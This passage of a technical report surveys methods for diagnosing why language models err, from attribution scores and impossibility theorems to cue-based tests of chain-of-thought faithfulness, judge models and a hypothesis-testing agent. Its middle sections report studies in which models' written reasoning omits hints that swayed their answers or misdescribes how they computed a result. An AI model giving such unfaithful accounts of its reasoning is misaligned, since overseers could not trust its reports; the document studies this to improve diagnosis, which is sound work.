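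The input scores did little to explain the error. The opening brackets in the prompt and the word "brackets" both favoured the correct token, so the model had not ignored them, yet the wrong token led by a logit gap of 5.25. The graph showed that the influence of "First" and of the opening brackets grew at similar rates in the early layers. At layer 16 the brackets' relevance jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". But "First" made further large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets made two, at layers 22 and 24, and "First" ended with the higher relevance.

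This is a more precise diagnosis than "the model underweighted the brackets", because it identifies the layers where the correct answer lost its lead. It is still a description based on relevance scores, but activation patching at layers 18, 20 and 23 could test it by showing whether the error disappears without those contributions.

In a MATH case, the graph showed that most of the support for the wrong token came from the marker at the start of the text, and very little came from the reasoning in the prompt. Tan and colleagues conclude that the error came from internal bias, an existing preference that overrode the reasoning, and not from misinterpreting it. This conclusion calls for caution because transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first token whatever the text contains, which is why the researchers excluded such markers from their heatmaps.

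They also grouped 23 graphs automatically to look for distinct types of failure. The groups based on how relevance grew through the layers did not match those based on where it came from, so sorting failures from the graphs still requires human judgement. However, the largest shifts in influence usually occurred in the last third of the network's 28 layers.

#### Masking the words behind the error

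To check the scores, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens in 60 failures until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Masking about two tokens was enough, even though some prompts contained thousands. Tan and colleagues suggest using the scores to find the few words in a prompt that need rewriting. The two versions of LRP performed almost equally well, so the dispute over their rules may matter little for this purpose.

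The test is less informative about the study's main finding. It counts a success when the model abandons the wrong token, even if the model does not choose the right one. It also masks the words that pushed hardest towards the error, so it checks well for overweighting. An underweighted word has too little influence, so masking it should change almost nothing. To confirm underweighting, an investigator would have to strengthen the word, for example by repeating the instruction about commas, and see whether the error goes away.

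#### Larger models and later checkpoints

Tan and colleagues also tested the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the model on the IFEval prompts that Qwen3-0.6B had failed. The larger models corrected most of the errors. The researchers divided each text into the instruction (such as the ban on commas), the rest of the request and the answer so far. The instruction's total score was clearly negative in the larger models, which means that on balance it favoured the correct token, but it was not negative in the smallest model. The scores for the other two parts also shifted in favour of the correct token. In the cases that stayed wrong, the scores were almost the same in all three models.

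Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons and do not merely exploit other cues. The evidence is weaker than it looks. The scores roughly add up to the logit gap, which becomes negative when a model switches to the correct token, so the scores must become more negative overall. It is more useful to know which scores changed. One would hope to see the change in the instruction's scores, but the scores for the other parts changed too.

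The researchers then followed the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They collected IFEval failures from step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, and examined the same cases at 12 later checkpoints. The model's preference for the wrong tokens declined steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between 8,000 and 10,000, mainly those for the request and the answer so far. The instruction's influence shifted more gradually.

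Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers moved all three parts further towards the correct tokens. The final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, changed them less. Tan and colleagues suggest that this stage mostly teaches multi-step reasoning, which IFEval does not test, and that earlier training had already corrected many of the errors.

Both comparisons start from cases that one model got wrong by a clear margin, so almost any other competent model would do better on them. All the failures came from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. A fairer comparison would include prompts that the small model or early checkpoint answered correctly, to test whether the larger model or later checkpoint neglects instructions in any of them.

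## The case for asking a language model what went wrong

People still had to interpret the heatmaps and graphs that Tan and colleagues made. A diagnosis in words can include the interpretation. It can state which sense the model gave to a word and describe faults that can't be traced to any single part of the input, such as a condition the model added to the problem.

People who use a closed model through a chat window can't see its gradients or activations, so a written explanation is often the only kind available. They can ask the model to explain itself, ask a second model to classify the error, or have an agent form and test hypotheses about the model.

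### Testing self-explanations with a cue

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It can follow the answer or come before it as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes on its way to an answer. The standard test of whether such an account is faithful uses a cue, a hint that has nothing to do with the merits of the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
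2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions that the cue influenced the answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives the example of a question about which culture built temple mounds. The model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly chose "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. A faithful response said that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the professor's choice deserved respect. An unfaithful one stated only that the Hohokam were known for their mounds. Anyone who read only the unfaithful response would conclude that the model didn't know the right answer, when it had actually given too much weight to the professor's opinion.

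Miles Turpin and colleagues published the first well-known results in 2023. They arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and that accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and justified whatever answer the model had picked.

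In 2025 Chua and Evans repeated the test to compare three reasoning models with ordinary models. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The table shows how often each model described the cue's influence after switching its answer.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
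| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1, described the professor's influence only 7 per cent of the time. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models scored close to zero.

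Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, whereas developers of ordinary models often reward the whole response, including the reasoning, for appealing to people. When Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate responses as such a reward system might, it preferred the ones that left out the cue. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward systems that developers use.

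Barez and colleagues cite less encouraging figures from another 2025 test, by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

### Results from 2026

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended on the kind of hint but had little relation to the model's size.

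| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its rate in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates also depend on the method of classification. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent and the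 rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3 per cent. A keyword search can't distinguish mentioning the professor from giving the professor's opinion as a reason.

Users may also see less than the researchers did. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) likewise reports that models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases. Someone diagnosing an error should read the reasoning trace, if the provider shows it, rather than rely on the summary in the answer.

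Agents receive much of their input from tools, such as a search of the user's email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 15 open-weight models handled hints about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some hints stated the preference and others only implied it, for instance through a browser history. Each hint appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the hint came from a tool, and less often when it was implicit. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

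However, an answer can match a preference by coincidence. Every scenario appeared with two opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match half of them. The overall match rate was between 43 and 58 per cent. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the hint, but the hint may still have had no influence in some of the cases where the model didn't acknowledge it.

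Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one question in each pair should get a "yes". Gemini 2.5 Flash said that India's Ajay River is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it usually said "no" again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

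The researchers called a pair of questions unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one than on the other and its errors matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. This was true of 13.49 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts. Even so, a user who saw only one of the two arguments about the river would have no reason to suspect that the wording of the question had affected the answer.

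### Incomplete accounts and useful ones

An explanation that leaves out a cue may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make this argument against the cue test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They took explanations from three small models that had failed the test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one, so the written reasoning had contributed to those answers.

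When asked to explain the same answer 16 times, Gemma-3-4B mentioned a professor's opinion at least once in nearly 90 per cent of cases, which suggests that a single short explanation had left it out. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. Extra attempts hardly helped for black squares and metadata.

This is a good reply to the claim that the reasoning is mere decoration. It helps less with diagnosing a misreading, because an account that omits the decisive cue does not explain the error, even if the rest of it is true.

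Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the strongest defence of self-explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Suppose that a model predicts heart disease for one patient and explains that age was the main reason. A reader can then predict that it may change its answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms. The researchers had five language models make such predictions, with and without the explanation, and calculated:

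gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 30 per cent. The new inputs were real records that differed from the original in at most two respects, such as a patient's age and sex. Using real records avoids the unnatural inputs that weaken many tests based on edits.

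Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain was between 11 and 36.5 per cent. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. The absolute improvement was modest, at 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the tasks were yes/no decisions about short descriptions. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

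A model can also propose a counterfactual edit to its input that it expects to change its answer, and this prediction is easy to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that the success rate of these edits rises by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in the Qwen 3 family but none among commercial models, so size may matter mainly for weaker models.

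*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) expresses doubt that any of this is real introspection and notes that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision. If someone asks for reasons in the same prompt, the model may therefore explain a different decision from the one that first went wrong.

### Judge models that classify errors

A judge model assesses another model's answers. Judges can process far more answers than people can, and they require no information about the failing model. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to name the type of error as well as give a score. Their framework has six primary categories (instruction following, response quality, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other errors), divided into 15 secondary ones. It does not separate misreadings from other failures, but the category definitions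 allow a rough sorting.

| Is it a misreading? | Secondary categories |
|---|---|
| Usually | Content, format or length that does not fit the instruction; missing answers to some of the questions |
| Sometimes | Hallucination; refusal to answer; irrelevant material; incorrect answer; error in the reasoning; error in its result |
| Rarely or never | Truncated answer; repetition; grammatical error; unsafe content |
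| Unclear | Other errors |

Even the first row includes exceptions, since a model can understand a word limit and still miscount. "Hallucination" covers answers that contradict the facts and answers that contradict the user's input, and only the second kind suggests a misreading. A model that computes an area when the question asked for a perimeter would probably get the same label as one that used the wrong formula, either "incorrect answer" or "result error". No category covers overweighting or taking a word in the wrong sense. The labels mostly describe what is wrong with the answer, not how the model arrived at it.

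The researchers collected 21,702 answers, mostly in Chinese, from two chatbots and paid annotators to label them, who found errors in 8,026. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on most of the data and compared it with other judges on the remaining 2,896 answers. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged answers that contain errors with the share of errors that the judge flags.

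| Judge | F1 for detecting an error | Accuracy in naming its category |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.613 | 0.441 |
| GPT-4 | 0.885 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 0.970 | 0.836 |

The trained judge did better because it raised fewer false alarms, though GPT-4 found slightly more of the real errors. The comparison favours the trained judge, which was trained on thousands of labels from the same annotators, while GPT-4 had to apply their conventions without that training. The GPT-4 version also dates from 2023. Every judge received a reference answer, which makes errors much easier to detect and is rarely available for real questions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge names only one error per answer, even when there are several.

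*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a judge without reference answers on a much larger scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 196,704 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. By its labels, ChatGPT failed to meet the user's goal in 18 per cent of the conversations left after invalid requests were removed. In 78 per cent of these failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. This is partly because most of the conversations consisted of a single request, which left no room for a complaint. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 54.7 per cent of failures.

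The most common pattern among these unnoticed failures was "drift", in which ChatGPT pursued a goal related to but different from the user's. Drift sounds like a form of misreading. Another pattern, "silent mismatch", includes misunderstandings but also factual errors and evasive refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,038 of the failures and judged that in 79 per cent of them ChatGPT had answered when it should have asked what the user meant. Nobody tested whether a clarifying question would have prevented the failure. Potts and Sudhof each checked 100 conversations and found the labels accurate, but they read the judge's analysis alongside each conversation, which may have influenced them.

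Language models used as judges are good at finding answers worth checking. But they only guess at the cause from the text of the conversation, because they don't examine the failing model or try a different input.

### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

An agent can take the next step and run experiments. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built SAIA, which investigates image models. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has tools for generating, editing and describing pictures. Given a model and a concept such as "vase", it works as follows:

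1. It proposes attributes that the model might rely on, such as flowers in the vase.
2. It generates or edits pictures to vary those attributes, records the model's scores and revises its hypotheses until it reaches a conclusion.
3. A separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 include the object.
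4. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under investigation scores them.
5. If the two groups' scores are too similar, SAIA looks for the reason and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In one case, SAIA first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. In the test pictures, bears that a child was playing with scored highest, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most investigations stopped after two to four rounds. The researchers estimated that ten rounds cost about three dollars.

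To test whether SAIA's conclusions were right, the researchers built 130 models that each relied on a known attribute. The attributes were of 18 kinds, including an object's colour or material, its background, and the age or sex of a person using it. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the attribute. For example, a bird detector that relies on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird elsewhere.

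The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives. Milan describes what the highest-scoring pictures have in common, without running experiments. MAIA, an earlier agent, runs experiments but does not check its final conclusion. The third runs ten MAIA-style agents and keeps the best description. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than the others did, and they improved with each round. This measure favours SAIA, because it closely resembles the check that SAIA uses to decide when to stop.

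SAIA had a smaller advantage in a more independent comparison. GPT-4 read the true description of each model's reliance and chose which of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. When the reliance was strong, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over each rival's about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

SAIA's clearest gains over MAIA came on ten extra models that each relied on two attributes. Five gave full scores only when both attributes were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both attributes in four of them. The other five needed only one of the two attributes, and SAIA identified both in one model, probably because it stopped once it had found a sufficient explanation. MAIA didn't identify both attributes in any of the ten.

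SAIA also examined models in real use. It reported that CLIP, which matches images with text, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. A detector that responds less strongly to people away from crosswalks could be dangerous in a self-driving car. There is no known correct description of what these models rely on, so the evidence for SAIA's conclusions is that the models' scores rose and fell as predicted.

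SAIA did worse on models with unusual reliances, such as a detector that recognised aprons better on men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates. The image generator may also fail to produce a rare attribute convincingly. The built-in reliances are tidier than those a model would learn from data, since a separate program switches each one on or off.

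### Fluent but false accounts

The main objection to written diagnoses is that they can be plausible without being faithful. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the model's explanation is "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for a detection failure when the fault is a misclassification. They also estimate that about a fifth of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought depended on the written reasoning matching the model's computation.

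Supporters can reply that a model's explanation of its behavior can be tested by experiment. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so changing one input was enough to refute the explanation. Barez and colleagues accept this kind of use, since their objection is to relying on written reasoning without further checks.

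Experiments are better at refuting a stated reason than at finding an unstated one. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a prompt suggested that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4, and the model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4. Checking the arithmetic might expose a bad step, but only someone who thought to remove the suggestion would learn that it had determined the answer.

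A model's account of its own method is even harder to check from outside. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one, as taught in school. An attribution graph showed that it had combined an approximate sum, recalled as if from a table, with other addition steps. Both methods give 95, so checking the answer would not have shown that the description was wrong.

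## Does a score say how the model would behave?

Someone diagnosing a misreading usually wants to know what the model would do with a different input. An attribution score alone is not enough to predict this. The model may still respond to a part of the input that scores near zero, and increasing a part with a positive score may not raise the output. For some classes of model, researchers have proved that predictions based on such scores can be no better than guesses.

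The toy models in earlier sections did not show this problem, because the low score for "not" correctly indicated a fault in the model. Scores are harder to interpret when a request has two negative words. Suppose a model scores how strongly a request forbids deletion, using the formula not + fail − 2·not·fail. It correctly gives 1 to "do not delete the files" and "fail to delete the files", and 0 to "do not fail to delete the files", where the two words cancel.

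In the last request, though, "not" and "fail" both have a Shapley value of zero, because each raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if added second. Integrated gradients also give both words zero, yet removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1. An investigator who took the zeros to mean that the model ignores negation would report a fault in a model that handles negation correctly.

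### One feature, three models

The problem is easiest to see with a single feature, t. (A feature is any part of the input that gets its own score, such as a word or an applicant's income.) Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, so a single feature's score is just the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three models:

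- Model A outputs t.
- Model B rises at a slope of 2 until t = 0.75, then falls at a slope of 2.
- Model C outputs 4t(1 − t), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0.

| Model | Output at t = 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 1 | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Models A and B get the same score, but increasing t slightly from its input value raises A's output and lowers B's. Someone who trusted the positive score and wanted a higher output from B would change t in the wrong direction. Model C gets a score of 0, although reducing t from 1 to 0.9 raises its output from 0 to 0.36.

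The scores correctly describe the difference between the input and the baseline, but they contain no information about the direction of change at the input.

A positive score can mislead even when the model is linear. If the predicted risk of default falls steadily as income rises, an applicant with a below-average income gets a positive score for income because their predicted risk is higher than it would be with an average income, even though earning more would lower it.

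### No rule for interpreting the scores can help

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that for a large class of methods, no way of interpreting the scores can separate model A from model B. They treat diagnosis as a hypothesis test. The user starts with a specific question about the model, such as how income affects the predicted probability of a loan default, or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. The user then applies a rule that converts the scores to a "yes" or "no".

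Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that it returns "yes" when the model really has the behaviour in question, and specificity is the probability that it returns "no" when the model doesn't. Both numbers refer to the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" at random 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Every such guesser has a total of exactly 1, so a useful rule needs a higher total. The theorem rules this out for any method that is complete and linear:

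sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Models A and B show why. Suppose the question is whether a slightly larger t would raise the output. It would for A but not for B, yet the rule receives a score of 1 in both cases. If the rule answers "yes" to that score with probability p, it is right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1 for any p.

The same argument applies to inputs with many features if the method is linear, meaning that its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. When a model adds a function of income, a function of age and so on, Shapley values and integrated gradients score each feature by its own function. The one-feature example can therefore be one term in a much larger model, and the other features' scores provide no information about that term.

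The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave in any of the disputed ways near the input and compensate elsewhere. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the region that the question is about, which leaves room for the model to compensate. Model B uses this room when it climbs to 1.5 before falling back to 1. A class of only straight lines would fail the first assumption, because the score and the distance from the baseline would determine the slope. Neural networks easily satisfy the first assumption, according to Bilodeau and colleagues.

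The conclusion covers SHAP and integrated gradients, and it applies to several common uses of scores. These include finding spurious features, which this report calls shortcuts, and recourse, which means advising people what to change to get a different decision.

### The gradient and its limits

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. For models A, B and C it gives slopes of 1, −2 and −4, which by definition describe how each output responds to a very small change in t. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds for small enough changes but not in general for larger ones.

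In Model B, the gradient's advantage can disappear quickly as the change in input grows. The slope is −2, so reducing t should raise the output. Reducing t by 0.1 does raise it, from 1 to 1.2, but reducing t by 0.5 leaves the output at 1, and reducing t by 0.75 lowers it to 0.5. The gradient is therefore the better guide to small changes in a number such as income. It is less helpful for predicting the effect of deleting a word, which is a large change.

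It is hard to know how small a change to the input must be for a gradient to predict its effect. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies this question for tabular data. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already revealed. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, because such a model can have the reported slope at the input and then bend sharply in any direction.

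Gradients become informative when the user also knows a limit on the model's slopes and on its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If the curvature never exceeds K, a change of size h in one feature moves the output by the slope times h, with an error of at most Kh²/2. The predicted direction is certain as long as h is smaller than twice the slope's absolute value divided by K. Model C has a slope of −4 at the input and a curvature of 8, so any reduction in t smaller than 1 must raise its output. This limit is exact, since the output returns to 0 only when t reaches 0.

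Günther and colleagues find the same pattern for other methods. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for sufficiently shallow ones. The smallest counterfactual edits are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the output can change only at a limited rate. The problem is less any one method than trying to draw conclusions about an arbitrarily complicated model from a description of one point.

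### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises for neural networks on real data. On eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, they compared what the scores implied about the networks with how the networks behaved. They report that the theorem's conclusion applies. Eight datasets are too few to establish how common the failure is, but they are enough to show that it isn't limited to contrived functions.

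*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends querying the model repeatedly. Once the user has settled on a question, they can change the input in the relevant way and see how the output changes. To find out whether a slightly larger t raises the output of model B, they only need to compare the outputs at t = 1 and t = 1.01. The paper describes this approach as simple and direct, and says it can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. The previous sections on interventions used the same approach, and the paper adds a proof that it can succeed where SHAP and integrated gradients fail.

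A question about all the features changing together requires querying the model across every combination of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that this takes about 20,000 evaluations for ten features, and the count grows exponentially with the number of features. A question about one feature takes far fewer, because the others stay fixed and all the queries lie along one line.

Queries also leave gaps between the tested points. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold even when the user has any finite number of explanations instead of one, and a finite number of queries has a similar limitation. A model could do anything between two queried inputs unless something limits how fast its output changes. If the output can't change by more than 2 per unit of t, as in models A and B, queries spaced 0.1 apart determine it to within 0.1 everywhere between them. Without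 such a limit, queries establish only what the model does on the inputs tested. That is still enough for many diagnoses, since the investigator often cares about one particular edit, such as removing "not".

### When a low score justifies ignoring a feature

Developers often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and discard features with a low average. This seems safer than relying on one score, because positive and negative values don't cancel out, and a feature that matters for any sizeable group of inputs should have a high average.

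Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that the usual way of discarding features based on these values is not safe. They constructed a function of two features with data that lie on a ring. The function clearly depends on both features, but the SHAP value of the first is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because the usual version of SHAP replaces a missing feature with values from other examples, which often produces combinations outside the ring. The researchers chose the function's values there to cancel the first feature's real effect.

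Their solution takes one extra step:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, which breaks the links between features.
2. Compute the SHAP values on the shuffled data.
3. Average their absolute values for each feature.

If a feature's average over all such combinations is zero, the model's output provably does not depend on the feature. If the average is small, removing the feature can have only a small effect. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, the usual way of estimating SHAP values, even if its estimates are inaccurate.

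The same idea solves the problem with the double negative. Suppose "not" and "fail" each appear in half of all requests, independently of each other, and SHAP averages over such requests instead of using an empty baseline. Each word then has an average absolute score of 0.25 and no longer looks irrelevant.

A low average score on shuffled data is good evidence that the model ignores a feature, but a high one does not prove that the feature affects realistic inputs. Shuffling can combine a child's age with a surgeon's income, and a feature may score high only because of how the model handles such impossible cases. This evidence is also about the model as a whole, so a single low score for a word in one prompt does not justify concluding that the model ignored that word.

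### Ranking correlated features

Many reports on models give a ranking of features instead of the scores themselves. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can have three properties that people tend to expect of it:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance score.
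- A stable ranking stays the same when developers retrain the model, for example with a different random seed.
- A complete ranking decides every pair of features and leaves no ties.

"Complete" does not mean here what it means for integrated gradients, where it is about scores adding up. *The Attribution Impossibility* misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both properties.

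A ranking of features can't always be complete, stable and faithful at once. Suppose a lender's data include income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much the same information. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a faithful ranking must put income first for the first model and the ratio first for the second.

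Caraker and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The central theorem has one premise, which they call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, some training runs rank the first higher and others rank the second higher. The Lean check confirms that the contradiction follows from this premise, but it doesn't establish whether the premise holds for a given dataset and training method. The main argument for the premise is that if two features are interchangeable in the data and the training method treats them identically, which one a model relies on more is random, and each order occurs half the time.

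Real features are rarely interchangeable, so the importance order of two correlated features is unstable only if they are also about equally useful to the model. In a standard breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order flipped 48 per cent of the time across 50 trained models. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance swapped places only 2 per cent of the time. Part of the instability came from using different test data for each model. When the researchers held the test data fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

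#### What this means for an audit

An auditor might find that a lending model relies more on postcode than on income, and report that it discriminates by using postcode as a stand-in for race. Caraker and colleagues conclude that if the two features are correlated and about equally important, an audit of another model trained the same way on the same data has an even chance of ranking income above postcode.

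That is true of the training process but not of the model in use. As they acknowledge, a fixed model has a fixed ranking, and the auditor may be right that this one relies more on postcode than on income. But the auditor cannot infer that the next version will do the same, or that postcode rather than income is the source of the problem. If postcode were removed, the retrained model might get the same information from income. The newsgroup classifier described earlier probably had the same risk, since after "Posting" was deleted from its training data, it could still have used "Host" to identify the same headers.

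The instability matters most to people who receive a single reason for a decision. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on which model produced it. The data were artificial, so the percentage does not apply to real lenders.

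Their remedy is to give up completeness. Developers train many models, average the importance scores and report a tie when the difference is too small to be reliable. An honest notice would then list income and the debt ratio together. This can take many models. For the two tumour measurements, averages over 25 models still disagreed about the order 29.8 per cent of the time. The reported rate for averages over 50 models is zero, but this means little because the researchers had only 50 models, so every average used the same ones. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

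Averaging scores across models shows which features models of this kind tend to use, but someone investigating a particular wrong answer needs to know which features the deployed model used. The deployed model's own scores are more relevant here, provided they come with a warning about correlated features. Changing the correlated features, separately and together, and querying the model each time would be better still.

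### How often do scores mislead?

Worst-case theorems do not show how often real models behave like B or C. If a trained network responds almost linearly to income, the sign of the score will usually be a good guide once the user accounts for the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with an average-case result, in which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. But the average is over a mathematically defined collection of models, which may not resemble the ones people train, so it does not estimate the error rate in practice.

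Another reply is that a score can be useful without proving anything, because it can help researchers decide what to test, as the horse heatmaps did. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem when exploring data or debugging code. They worry more about legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect an explanation to be reliable.

This defence works better for high scores than for low ones. A follow-up test will expose a misleadingly high score, but a word with a misleadingly low score may never be tested, because the investigator has no reason to pick it. Low scores are also the usual evidence for underweighting, the most common fault that Tan and colleagues found in language models. Someone who suspects that a model underweights a word should therefore test the word whatever its score.

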